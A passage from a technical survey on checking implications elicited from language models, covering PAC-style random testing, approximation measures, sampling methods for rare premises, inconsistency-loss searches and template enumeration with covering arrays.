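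With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first batch needs 369 cases and the hundredth needs 7,232. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) show in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* that the batches can grow much more slowly, because the risks assigned to the tests only need to add up to at most δ. For example, if the i-th test gets a risk of δ/(i(i + 1)), the hundredth batch needs only 1,216 cases.

Random counterexamples can even be better for the learner than those from a teacher who knows everything. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also works for mammals. Suppose exactly one of the 6,791 species has some property, and the learner has to guess which. A counterexample to a wrong guess can be either the guessed species, which lacks the property, or the right one, which has it. An unhelpful teacher can always return the guessed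 species and force up to 6,790 guesses. A random choice between the two reveals the answer half the time, so a few guesses are usually enough.

### What the guarantee promises

A learner that stops in this way has a *probably approximately correct* hypothesis, often shortened to PAC. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines the term for a hypothesis h, a truth f and a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must satisfy

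P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

Servedio explains that both allowances are necessary. Exact correctness could require seeing every possible case, to rule out very rare exceptions, and even approximate correctness can fail if the sample happens to be unrepresentative. The guarantee holds whatever distribution the sample comes from, but it covers only cases drawn from that same distribution. In Servedio's example, an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah may get no benefit from that knowledge in a rain forest.

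A more serious limitation for elicited implications is that the guarantee limits only the overall share of cases on which the list is wrong, not how often each rule fails where it applies. Suppose ε is 1%, we draw mammal species with equal weight, and the list contains the rule "every monotreme bears live young". This rule is false of every monotreme, but monotremes are only 0.07% of mammal species, so the rule makes the list wrong on 0.07% of cases, well within the tolerance.

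In general, a guarantee of ε implies only that

violation rate ≤ ε / premise rate.

When the premise rate is below ε, the right-hand side is more than 100%, so an implication can fail for every object that satisfies its premise and still pass. To limit the violation rate to 1% for a premise rate of 0.1%, ε would have to be 0.001%, and a single test would need about 300,000 draws. This is the same number as before, because testing the rules together doesn't make relevant objects more common.

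The premise may be rarer in the sample than it is among real objects. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2017), in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases*, apply Angluin's method to implications and draw sets of attributes rather than objects. In the basic version every set is equally likely, so each attribute is included independently with probability 1/2. Only one set in 128 then contains every attribute of a seven-attribute premise, however common that combination is among real objects. With ε at 1%, the guarantee therefore gives no information about whether any individual rule with seven or more attributes in its premise is true.

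Their own case study, which uses a table of 13 airlines and the nine regions of the world they flew to, contains an example. With ε and δ both at 0.1, one run reproduced the exact list of 13 rules, except that a false rule replaced one of them. The false rule was that any airline flying to Africa, Latin America, Asia Pacific, Mexico, Europe, the United States and Canada also flies to the other two regions, the Middle East and the Caribbean. Lufthansa flew to those seven regions but not to the Caribbean, and the run never happened to draw that counterexample.

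Borchmann and colleagues are not worried by this because they say the rule still has very high confidence, which would mean a low violation rate. But in their table, Lufthansa is the only airline that flew to all seven regions, so the violation rate among airlines is 100%. The share of attribute sets to which the rule applies is small, though, at 4 out of 512.

### Weak and strong approximation

What should it mean for a list of implications to be approximately right? In their 2018 paper on Horn envelopes, Borchmann and colleagues compare two definitions. Call a set of attributes *closed* under a list if it obeys every rule on the list, so that it contains a rule's conclusion whenever it contains the premise. With m attributes there are 2ᵐ possible sets. The distance between a learned list and the exact list is then either

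- *weak*: the share of the 2ᵐ sets that are closed under one list but not under the other, or
- *strong*: the share of the 2ᵐ sets from which the two lists lead to different conclusions.

A list is a weak or strong approximation if the corresponding distance is at most ε.

Under the weak version, a badly wrong list can count as close to the truth. A list whose only rule is "nothing → contradiction" implies that no object exists. No set of attributes is closed under this list, so its weak distance from the truth is the share of sets that are closed under the exact list, which is often tiny.

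For example, let the attributes be "heavier than 1 kg", "heavier than 2 kg" and so on up to 20 kg. An animal heavier than 5 kg is also heavier than 4 kg, so only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible sets are closed. The claim that no animal exists therefore has a weak distance of 0.002% from the truth. Its strong distance is 100%, because every set has some animal with all its attributes, while the claim leads to a contradiction from every set.

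The loophole matters for real data. A popular test set describes 101 zoo animals, with a separate attribute for each number of legs and each type of animal. Yarullin and Obiedkov estimate that at most about 0.5% of the attribute sets are closed, so weak approximation is uninformative here unless ε is 0.005 or less.

The strong version doesn't fix this for the zoo data, although it is meant to. Tossing a coin for each of six leg counts and seven types nearly always selects at least two leg counts or at least two types, and no animal has more than one of either. A contradiction follows from any such set under the exact list, just as it does under the claim that no animal exists. The two lists can disagree only on sets with at most one leg count and at most one type, which make up (7/64) × (8/128), or 0.7%, of all sets. The absurd claim that no animal exists therefore counts as a strong approximation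 for any ε above 0.7%.

This probably also explains an odd result in the 2018 paper. In one run on the zoo data with ε = 0.01, the procedure returned 24 implications, six of them false. One of the false ones was that every six-legged animal flies and is hairy and venomous, which is true of a honeybee but not of a flea. Yet the measured precision, defined as the share of random attribute sets for which the list yields only valid conclusions, was 1.00. Almost all of those sets combined attributes that no animal could have together, so any conclusion drawn from them was valid.

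Making ε smaller helps, but it requires many more questions to the expert. With ε at 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, Borchmann and colleagues obtained 24, 38 and 95 implications, against 141 in the exact list. The number of questions rose from about 60,000 to one million and then to 53 million. Their expert was a program that looked up the answers in a table, but asking even a cheap language model that many questions would be expensive.

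Results are much better on small problems. In the 2017 study, the procedure's precision and recall were both 0.999 on artificial tables with ten attributes at ε = 0.01. But ten attributes allow only 1,024 different sets, and by the time the procedure had learned ten rules, each batch contained more draws than that, so sampling came close to checking every set.

A better remedy is to draw the sample from a realistic distribution. Borchmann and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for any distribution of attribute sets, as long as the error is measured under the same distribution. If we draw real animals and use their attributes, the first draw refutes the claim that no animal exists. A false rule can still go undetected if its premise is rare.

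### A trial with language models as teachers

Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, tried random batches with language models as the teacher. Their goal was to reconstruct existing *ontologies*, formal descriptions of how the categories in a subject are related. Five were small and covered animals, cells, football, family generations and a university. Ten were medical and came from a much larger ontology, GALEN. The learner received only the vocabulary and had to find the rules by asking questions such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?"

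A statement that one category falls under another is called a *concept inclusion*. Some are more complicated, such as "conifers are gymnosperms that bear cones." To simulate an equivalence query, the program generated random concept inclusions, asked the language model whether each was true, and compared its answers with what followed from the rules learned so far.

The batch size was

ln(Aⁿ/δ) / ε,

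where A is the number of possible inclusions of four simple forms and n is the number of axioms in the original ontology. Aⁿ is thus roughly the number of candidate ontologies, and its logarithm appears because the bound has to hold for all of them at once. The university ontology has 588 possible inclusions and four axioms. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this gives

ln(588⁴/0.1) / 0.2 = 27.8 / 0.2 ≈ 139 questions.

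The largest batch, for one of the medical ontologies, was 6,163. In a real application n would be unknown beforehand, so one would have to guess how many axioms there are to find.

The teachers were four open models, now very old: Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Mixtral (47 billion). Each question was written in a formal notation or in plain English, and came with a short system prompt or an "advanced" one. Among other things, the advanced prompt told the model to answer "False" when unsure and to treat statements with many entities as probably false. The table shows averages for the five small ontologies. Recall is the share of the original ontology's inclusions that the learned one entails, and precision is the share of the learned ontology's inclusions that the original entails.

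| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By prompt** | | | |
| Formal notation, short prompt | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Plain English, short prompt | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Formal notation, advanced prompt | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Plain English, advanced prompt | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **By model** | | | |
| Llama 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
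| Mixtral | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Wording mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Recall was often high only because a model answered yes too readily. In some runs on the cell ontology, the Llama models led the learner to accept every possible inclusion. The best result on the animal ontology was an F1 of 0.78, for Mixtral with plain English and the short prompt. On the medical ontologies, Magnini and colleagues used only Mistral, and F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 in the nine runs that finished. Precision is somewhat understated throughout, because true statements that the original ontology didn't entail, such as that carnivores eat some animal, counted as errors.

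Current models would surely do better, so the result that involved no language model may be the more lasting one. Magnini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program that answered every membership query correctly. Precision was then 1 for every ontology, but recall was 0.794 for the university ontology, 0.859 for the one about generations, and between 0.916 and 1 for the others. Even with correct answers, the learner stopped on the university ontology with about a fifth of the true inclusions still missing.

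This is the rare-premise problem in another form. The learned university ontology was wrong on only 1.6% of the possible inclusions. A batch of 139 questions without a disagreement gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate, so it was not unusual for this ontology to pass the test. But the reported accuracy and recall imply that only about 8% of the possible inclusions are true, so there were about a fifth as many errors as true inclusions. The formal guarantee is even looser. With ε = 0.2, an ontology with no rules would be within the tolerance, though 139 random questions would almost certainly find a disagreement.

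The trial also differs from a held-out sample because it sampled concept inclusions, which are general statements, rather than objects. With Mistral as the teacher, the learner inferred that every carnivore is a mammal. A crocodile refutes that, but a crocodile could appear in the batch only if the vocabulary had a word for it. If the model's answer to "Can carnivore be considered a subcategory of mammal?" is yes, drawing that question at random only confirms the mistake. When a model answered no to a statement that followed from ones it had already answered yes to, the program counted the statement as true, so some contradictions that might have exposed an error never reached the learner.

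Sampling single cases, as Blum and colleagues did with a sentence template, avoids this problem. But when a premise is rare, nearly all the labels in a random sample still go to objects that don't satisfy it. Magnini and colleagues suggest that future work should look for "more efficient ways of finding counterexamples than random sampling". Any such method changes which objects are drawn, so the simple estimate k/n no longer applies unless the draws are reweighted.

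## How can sampling reach objects that satisfy a rare premise?

A random sample can miss every counterexample for two different reasons. Perhaps few objects satisfy the premise, or perhaps many do but hardly any of those fail the conclusion. A random draw finds a counterexample with probability

premise rate × violation rate,

so both kinds of rarity hurt an unrestricted sample equally. With a premise rate of 0.1% and a violation rate of 5%, the product is 0.005%, and a 95% chance of at least one counterexample takes

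ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00005) ≈ 59,900 draws.

If every draw satisfied the premise, the same calculation with 5% in place of 0.005% would give 59. How much this restriction saves depends on which rate is low:

| Premise rate | Violation rate | Unrestricted draws | Draws among objects that satisfy the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 59,900 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 59,900 | 2,995 |
| 100% | 0.005% | 59,900 | 59,900 |

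The running example, "mammal → bears live young", is like the bottom row when the draws come from a list of mammals.

A better example for the top row is "mammal, venomous → bears live young". Roughly twenty mammal species are venomous, depending on the definition of venom: the slow lorises, the vampire bats, the solenodons, a few shrews, and the platypus, whose males have a venomous spur. (A species counts as venomous here if either sex is.) The premise rate is about 0.3% and the violation rate about 5%. The platypus is the only counterexample, so a random sample needs about 6,450 of the 6,791 mammal species for a 95% chance of including it. Someone with a list of the venomous species needs to label at most about twenty.

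### Filtering a database

The easiest way to get objects that satisfy the premise is to look them up. Survey statisticians have the same problem with rare groups of people, and *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) calls sampling such a group relatively straightforward when the sampling list shows who belongs to it. A database with a field for venom would return the venomous mammals in one query. The remaining work is to label the results, including for the premise if the test uses the model's own labels.

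A database query can't find objects that the database leaves out. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, is a natural choice for general subjects, but *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) points out that it is not designed to be complete. Wikidata also doesn't add the class memberships that its entries imply. If an item belongs to a class that is part of a larger one, the item belongs to the larger class too, but a query for direct members of the larger class misses it. The query has to follow the chain of classes to find the item.

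A blank field is harder to fix. If the platypus is in the database but its venom field is blank, the filter drops the only counterexample. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, concluded that their form, scale and causes all need more study.

*SQuIREL* (2026) describes Recoin, a tool that flags likely gaps by comparing an item with similar items and picking the five most common properties that it lacks. If those properties occur in 70% of the similar items on average, Recoin rates the item as 30% complete. Recoin is unlikely to help with a rare premise. For example, venom is so unusual among mammals that a missing entry for it would hardly ever be among the five.

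Missing objects matter most when they differ from the recorded ones. Suppose 100 objects satisfy the premise, but filtering the database returns only 80 of them. If all 80 satisfy the conclusion and 5 of the missing 20 do not, the true violation rate is 5%, but filtering would find no violations, however carefully someone labels the results.

The standard remedy for an incomplete list is to combine it with a random sample of everything not on it. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) describes a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s that used this method. The researchers compiled as full a list as possible from schools, social agencies and organisations for the deaf, and included everyone on it who was eligible. They also sampled the area at a rate of 1 in 120 to find deaf people whom the list had missed. For an elicited implication, the random sample takes the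 most work, because objects that satisfy the premise are even rarer among the unlisted ones.

### Rejecting candidates that fail the premise

If there is no usable list, one can draw objects at random and discard those that fail the premise. This is the same procedure as for any held-out sample, so the estimate k/n still applies.

Labelling the conclusion only for objects that satisfy the premise reduces only the number of conclusion labels, to 59. At a premise rate of 0.1%, finding those 59 objects still takes 59,000 draws on average, each with at least one label. When the premise has several parts, asking about them one at a time and stopping at the first "no" reduces the number of questions. If the premise consists of three independent attributes, each of which 10% of objects have, this takes an average of 1.11 questions per object instead of three. When some attributes are rarer than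 others, asking about the rarer ones first lowers the average.

A further saving comes from screening with something cheap, such as a keyword search or a small model, and sending only the survivors to an expensive labeller. Kalton and Anderson's example is a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county, in which a questionnaire determined who would see a neurologist. They pass on two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming:

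- The expensive check should cost at least six times as much as the cheap one, and preferably forty times or more.
- Among the rejected objects, the share that really belong to the rare group should be less than a quarter of that group's share of the whole population.

If 100 of 100,000 objects satisfy the premise, the second rule allows the screen to wrongly reject about 25 of those 100. This standard is demanding because objects the screen wrongly rejects are lost for good. Errors also add up across attributes. If each of three labels is wrongly "no" for 2% of the objects that satisfy the premise, and the errors are independent, the screen loses about 6% of those objects.

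Wrong acceptances do less harm if somebody checks the accepted objects. A screen that wrongly accepts 1% of the objects that fail the premise lets through about 1,000 of them along with the 100 that satisfy it, but checking 1,100 objects is much less work than checking 100,000. So it makes sense to start with a loose standard. Kalton and Anderson mention a survey of children's hearing that used a lower threshold for hearing loss at home than in the laboratory.

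When objects that satisfy the premise occur in clusters, finding one can lead to others. In a method from telephone surveys, interviewers draw a cluster with probability proportional to its size and check one member. They drop the cluster if that member lacks the rare trait; otherwise they continue within it until they have found a fixed number of others with the trait. With genera as the clusters, a search that found one venomous slow loris would go on to the rest. But the platypus is alone in its genus, so the search could not reach it through another species. Clusters that run out before the fixed number is reached also need extra weight in the analysis.

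### Oversampling subgroups

One can also divide the domain into subgroups and draw more heavily from those where the premise is common. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of the domain but contains 80% of the objects that satisfy the premise. If the premise holds for 0.1% of the whole domain, it holds for 8% of the subgroup, so finding 59 objects that satisfy it takes about 740 draws from the subgroup instead of 59,000 from the whole domain.

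Sampling only this subgroup would miss the other 20%, so estimating the rate for the whole domain also requires draws from outside it. Kalton and Anderson calculate how much precision improves when the draws are divided optimally between the subgroup and the rest. Their examples assume that 5% of the population belongs to the rare group and that every draw costs the same. Here, the last column is the variance of the estimated violation rate relative to that of a plain random sample.

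| Subgroup's share of the domain | Premise rate in the subgroup | Share of premise-satisfying objects in the subgroup | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 50% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.10 |

Oversampling helps only if the premise is common in the subgroup and the subgroup contains most of the objects that satisfy it. In the third row, the best plan samples the subgroup at six times the rate of the rest and halves the variance. If an object that satisfies the premise costs ten times as much to process as one that doesn't, for example because a specialist has to label the conclusion, the relative variance rises from 0.50 to 0.76. These figures also assume that somebody knows the subgroups' premise rates in advance.

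Subgroups can also help find rare violations, which filtering and screening cannot. Zoologists divide living mammals into about 27 orders, one of which is the monotremes. Drawing one species from each order guarantees an egg-layer after 27 labels, whereas a random sample needs 3,060 labels for a 95% chance of finding one. One counterexample in 27 is 3.7%, about fifty times the true violation rate, so the draws must be weighted to estimate how often the rule fails.

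This works so well because zoologists had already put the exceptions in a group of their own. If the only egg-laying mammal were a rodent, it would be one species among more than 2,500 in its order, and sampling by order would make it harder to find. Dividing by order also helps little with the rule about venom, because a single draw from the primates will almost certainly not be a slow loris, and a single draw from the monotremes is the platypus only one time in five. When nobody knows where the exceptions are, dividing the domain in several unrelated ways is probably safer than relying on one.

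Atypical objects may not form a subgroup that anyone has listed. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) builds them one part at a time. For a rule such as "anyone allergic to an ingredient of a dish cannot eat the dish", its program fills in the allergen, then the ingredient, then the dish. At each step, a language model suggests up to 200 values, a second model rejects those that break the premise, and a third ranks the rest so that the program can favour the least likely. The average log-likelihood of the statements fell by 0.48 with this method, but rose slightly when ChatGPT or GPT-4 was simply asked for "less frequent terms". GPT-4 was 21% worse, in relative terms, at spotting incorrect statements when the statements were unusual. All these models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful because it constructs objects that satisfy the premise instead of waiting for them to turn up.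 It misses any object that the first model doesn't suggest or the second wrongly rejects.

### Searching by a score

None of these methods uses the model's answers about the conclusion to choose where to search next. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, did use them this way, with three small neural networks that predate today's language models. The networks (DAM, ESIM and cBiLSTM) performed natural language inference, which means they classified pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

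An object here is an ordered pair of sentences, and its attributes are the labels that a network gives it in each order. One rule is that contradiction is symmetric, so if a network labels "s₁, s₂" a contradiction, it should label "s₂, s₁" a contradiction too. A plain check reveals only whether a pair breaks the rule. To find out how close other pairs come, Minervini and Riedel defined the *inconsistency loss*

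max(0, p(premise) − p(conclusion)),

where p is the probability that the network assigns. For a premise with several parts, they take the lowest of the parts' probabilities. The loss is near 1 when the network is confident of the premise and equally confident that the conclusion is false. It is near 0 when the network rejects the premise, so a search for high values moves towards objects that satisfy the premise and fail the conclusion at the same time.

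A search that only maximised the loss could end in gibberish. Minervini and Riedel therefore limited the *perplexity* of the sentences, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The search then works as follows:

1. Take sentences from the dataset.
2. Make many edited versions. An edit changes one word, deletes a phrase, or inserts a phrase from another sentence.
3. Discard the versions whose perplexity is above the limit.
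4. Keep the version with the highest inconsistency loss.

In one of their examples, the sentences were "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". DAM's answers for the two orders were consistent, with a loss of 0.01. The search then replaced "pushing" with "carrying" in the second sentence. With the carrying sentence first, DAM gave a probability of 0.93 that the two contradict each other. With the bed sentence first, the probability was only about 0.01, so the loss was

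0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92.

Contradiction is symmetric by definition, so if a model says that one sentence contradicts another but not the reverse, at least one of its answers must be wrong. We can tell this without deciding whether pushing a bed rules out carrying something. An elicited implication isn't true by definition, so a high loss shows only that the model's labels break the rule, and the rule itself may be wrong.

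The perplexity limit was not strict enough to exclude nonsensical sentences. The published results include "A dog is hosting an event" and a sentence about sleeping skiers. A stricter limit might remove these, but it might also remove real exceptions, which are often surprising, such as a mammal that lays eggs. Editing works better for described situations, such as requests or tenancy disputes, than for species, because changing a word in an animal's description seldom describes another real animal.

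Before searching, Minervini and Riedel measured how often the networks broke four rules on the training portion of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They divided by the number of cases in which the premise held, so these are violation rates in the sense used here:

| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence entails itself | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| If s₁ contradicts s₂, then s₂ contradicts s₁ | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
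| If s₁ entails s₂, then s₂ does not contradict s₁ | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| If s₁ is neutral towards s₂, then s₂ does not contradict s₁ | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |

The networks had been trained on the pairs in the reference distribution, so the rates for new sentences could be higher. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead tested symmetry on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions. A version of BERT trained on SNLI broke the rule on 18.6% of all pairs, and on 60.3% of the pairs to which it applied. They counted a pair once if the model labelled either order a contradiction. Counting each order separately would reduce the 60.3% to about 43%, which is still far above the rates for DAM and ESIM, although BERT is a different model.

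Minervini and Riedel also used the loss to select sentence pairs without editing them. They took the 100 pairs in SNLI's test set with the highest loss for DAM and added a reversed version of each, with human labels. DAM's accuracy was 86.3% on the ordinary test set and 47.4% on the resulting set.

The 47.4% is DAM's accuracy, the share of its labels that agreed with human ones. It doesn't measure how often DAM violated the symmetry rule, because a network can satisfy the rule by being wrong in both orders, or break it by being right in only one. Accuracy also depends on how many of the top-ranked pairs are selected. It was 47.9% with 500 pairs and 51.7% with 1,000. The selected pairs were especially hard for the network used to select them. ESIM got 72.4% of the set selected with DAM right, and DAM got 81.5% of the set selected with cBiLSTM right.

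### Inconsistency scores for current models

The same loss works with any model that gives probabilities. If a label is "yes" whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, a loss above 0.5 guarantees a counterexample by the model's labels, since the premise's probability must then be above 0.5 and the conclusion's below it. A smaller loss can occur with or without a counterexample. For example, a loss of 0.10 can come from a premise at 0.55 and a conclusion at 0.45, which make a counterexample, or from 0.99 and 0.89, which don't.

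Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, object to linear scores like this one because they treat a gap of 0.10 in the same way everywhere. They prefer to measure the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For an implication whose premise has probability p and whose conclusion has a lower probability q, this works out as

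−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

This measure gives 0.010 when the premise and conclusion have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and 0.057 when they have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01. That makes sense for forecasts, where 11% and 1% are very different, but it is less suitable for finding counterexamples, because a model that gives the premise a probability of 11% has in effect rejected it. The simple difference between the two probabilities is probably better, with a requirement that the premise's probability p be above 0.5.

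*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) computed the inconsistency loss for Qwen3.8-27B and for Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items had exactly one of three labels, so "the label is X" implies "the label is not Y". The loss averaged 0.033 for Qwen and exceeded 0.05 in 14.5% of the checks. For Jev, it averaged 0.013 and exceeded 0.05 in 8.4% of the checks. The paper did not search for large losses, so a search should find much larger values.

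Some of the violations a search found would result from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Qwen's first-word probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, this happened in 10 pairs, and it more often favoured "yes" for both. A search based on first-word probabilities would therefore find spurious violations of rules whose conclusions contain "not", such as "mammal → does not lay eggs".

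The phrasing of a property can matter even more if the score uses the probability that a word continues a sentence. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used such probabilities to test implications like "A Golden Retriever is a dog → A Golden Retriever is a mammal" on models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the Gemma-3 family, the conclusion's probability minus the premise's fell from 0.17 in the smallest model to −0.24 in the largest, so the largest model looked the least consistent. This is probably because people usually call golden retrievers dogs, not because the largest model was worse at recognizing them as mammals, although the researchers did adjust the probabilities for the number of plausible continuations. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each attribute avoids this problem.

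Models can also do very well on such checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models rarely gave an outcome a higher probability than a second outcome that the first implies. But the outcomes came from real forecasting questions, which nobody had chosen to make the models fail.

Few searches seem to try to maximise inconsistency in current models. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) lists attacks that degrade consistency as an underexplored topic. The most similar recent search, in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025), looks for factual errors instead. It started from 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs, and GPT-4o wrote questions about each. Whenever a model got more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program retrieved the most similar paragraphs from a collection of 28.8 million. It then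 tested the model on a random 40 of those it had retrieved, and repeated the process until the budget ran out. The average error rate across eight models was 0.38, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method of generating hard questions.

With the inconsistency loss in place of the error rate, this method would search for counterexamples to an elicited implication. It would move between real objects instead of editing sentences, so it would not need a perplexity limit. But like cluster sampling, it would find new failures only near old ones, so it could miss an exception unlike any of them, however long it ran.

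## What does enumerating objects from templates find?

Enumeration tries every object that a template can describe, whether or not the model has failed on anything similar. It works as follows:

1. Write a description with slots in it, and fix the parts that make the premise true.
2. List the possible values for each remaining slot.
3. Generate every combination of values, leaving out any that are impossible.
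4. Put each combination into words.
5. Ask the model for the labels that the implication needs.

If the free slots have v₁, v₂, …, vₖ possible values, the number of combinations is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ,

minus those left out in step 3. Every description states the premise, so a rare premise costs nothing extra, although the model may still disagree that a particular description satisfies it.

Enumerating objects from templates works better for people, requests and situations than for species. There are thousands of ways to fill in a template for a tenancy dispute, and nearly all of them describe a dispute that could happen. But a template for species can produce descriptions that no animal fits, such as "a venomous mammal that weighs 40 kg and lives in trees".

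### Occupations and pronouns

The best worked example, now a historical one, is Blum and colleagues' study of which occupations four early language models associated with men or with women. The models were the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word instead of holding a conversation. The template was "[blank] was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", and the label was the pronoun the model predicted for [blank].

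One implication about these sentences, "nurse → She", holds if the model predicts "She" in every sentence about a nurse. A counterexample is a sentence about a nurse for which it predicts "He". The nurse's actual gender doesn't matter. The researchers' data included a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, but the model strongly preferred "She" for the sentence about him (0.79 against 0.07), so that sentence is not a counterexample.

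With five periods, nine continents and ten occupations, the template produces

5 × 9 × 10 = 450

fully specified sentences. Each slot could also be "unknown", which raises the total to 6 × 10 × 11 = 660.

Blum and colleagues did not go through them all. They drew random batches in place of equivalence queries, as Angluin had proposed, and capped the number of equivalence queries at 50, 100 or 200. They did ten runs for each model and cap. With the cap at 200, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models: "She" for nurses, and "He" for priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers. The average time per run, in hours, was:

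| Cap on equivalence queries | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 |

A complete pass would have taken 660 predictions per model, which models this small can probably make in minutes. Random draws are inefficient in such a small space because they repeat sentences. If exactly one of the 660 sentences is an exception and each is equally likely to be drawn, it takes about 1,980 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as the complete pass. But the experiment was meant to demonstrate a general method, which would also work with a template that has too many combinations to list.

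### What a complete pass would have settled

Many of the extracted rules appeared in only some of the ten runs. With BERT-base and a cap of 200, for example, eight runs produced the rule that the model predicts "She" for every dancer from South America. Appearing in eight runs doesn't show whether the rule is true of the model, but checking six predictions would, because the rule applies to only six sentences, one for each period and one for "unknown".

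With the cap at 100, the search probably missed a counterexample in RoBERTa-large. Seven of the ten runs produced the rule that a singer gets "He" only if born before 1875. With the cap at 200, fewer than seven runs produced that rule, but at least seven produced a narrower one, that no singer born between 1951 and 1970 gets "He". Since the broad rule entails the narrow one, the longer runs had probably found a "He" for a singer from some other period.

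If a complete pass finds no "He" in the 60 sentences about nurses, the violation rate among those sentences is exactly zero. A random sample of 60 with no violations would give only a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the rate. The result is exact only if the model gives the same answer every time, which a chatbot may not do. If the pass finds k violations among N sentences, k/N is the violation rate only for a reference distribution in which every combination is equally common, and few real populations are like that.

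A complete pass also can't find exceptions among values that nobody listed. Blum and colleagues picked the ten occupations from a list of 60 because the models were clearly biased about them, so the rules don't cover the other 50. The list of continents was more inclusive and had both "Australia" and "Oceania". In all ten runs with the cap at 200, BERT-large gave a lawyer "She" only when the sentence contained "Australia". "Oceania" didn't have the same effect, so the exception depended on the word more than on the place, and a list with only one of the two names might have missed it.

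Other combinations are on the list but make little sense. The template is in the present tense, so a dancer "born before 1875" would now be over 150 years old. A fifth of the 450 sentences have this problem, and an exception found only among them would tell us little about how the model treats descriptions of living people. The published list of periods also includes "between 1975 and 1925", where 1975 is presumably a misprint for 1875. If the program used that wording, the mistake affected another fifth of the sentences.

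Changing "is" to "was" would make the old birth dates plausible, but it might also change the predictions. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which the tense of a template affected how strongly models linked gender to occupation. Checking every listed object and finding no violations therefore proves only that there are none among those objects in the listed wordings.

### When there are too many combinations

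A template for tenancy disputes might have slots for ten jurisdictions, eight reasons for ending the lease, six kinds of home, five kinds of tenant and four lengths of lease, which makes 9,600 possible descriptions. A *covering array* is a smaller set of combinations in which every pair (or every triple) of values from different slots appears at least once.

The savings can be very large. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a word processor with ten formatting options that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to include every setting of every three options. For n slots with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover all groups of t values grows in proportion to

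vᵗ log n.

Adding slots therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or covering larger groups requires many. Random selection needs many more tests to cover the same groups. With ten slots of four values each, it takes more than 900 random tests to include every triple, compared with 151 chosen ones.

A design that covers all pairs needs at least as many tests as the product of the sizes of the two largest slots, which is 80 for the tenancy template. Covering all triples takes at least 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 tests. In Blum and colleagues' template, covering all pairs takes at least 9 × 10 = 90 tests, and 90 are enough. If the values in each slot are numbered from zero, each pair of continent and occupation can be tested with the period whose number is the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by five. Every period then occurs with every continent and every occupation.

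This design tests all ten occupations together. If we fix the occupation to test only the rule about nurses, covering every pair of period and continent takes all 45 sentences. Covering arrays save work only when at least three slots are free.

They can also leave out forbidden combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two three-value slots, two two-value slots and one constraint, in which nine tests cover every permitted pair of values.

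A pairwise design is sure to include a violation if every object with a certain pair of values is one. It may miss a violation that depends on three values. The 90-sentence design, for example, contains only a fifth of the possible triples.

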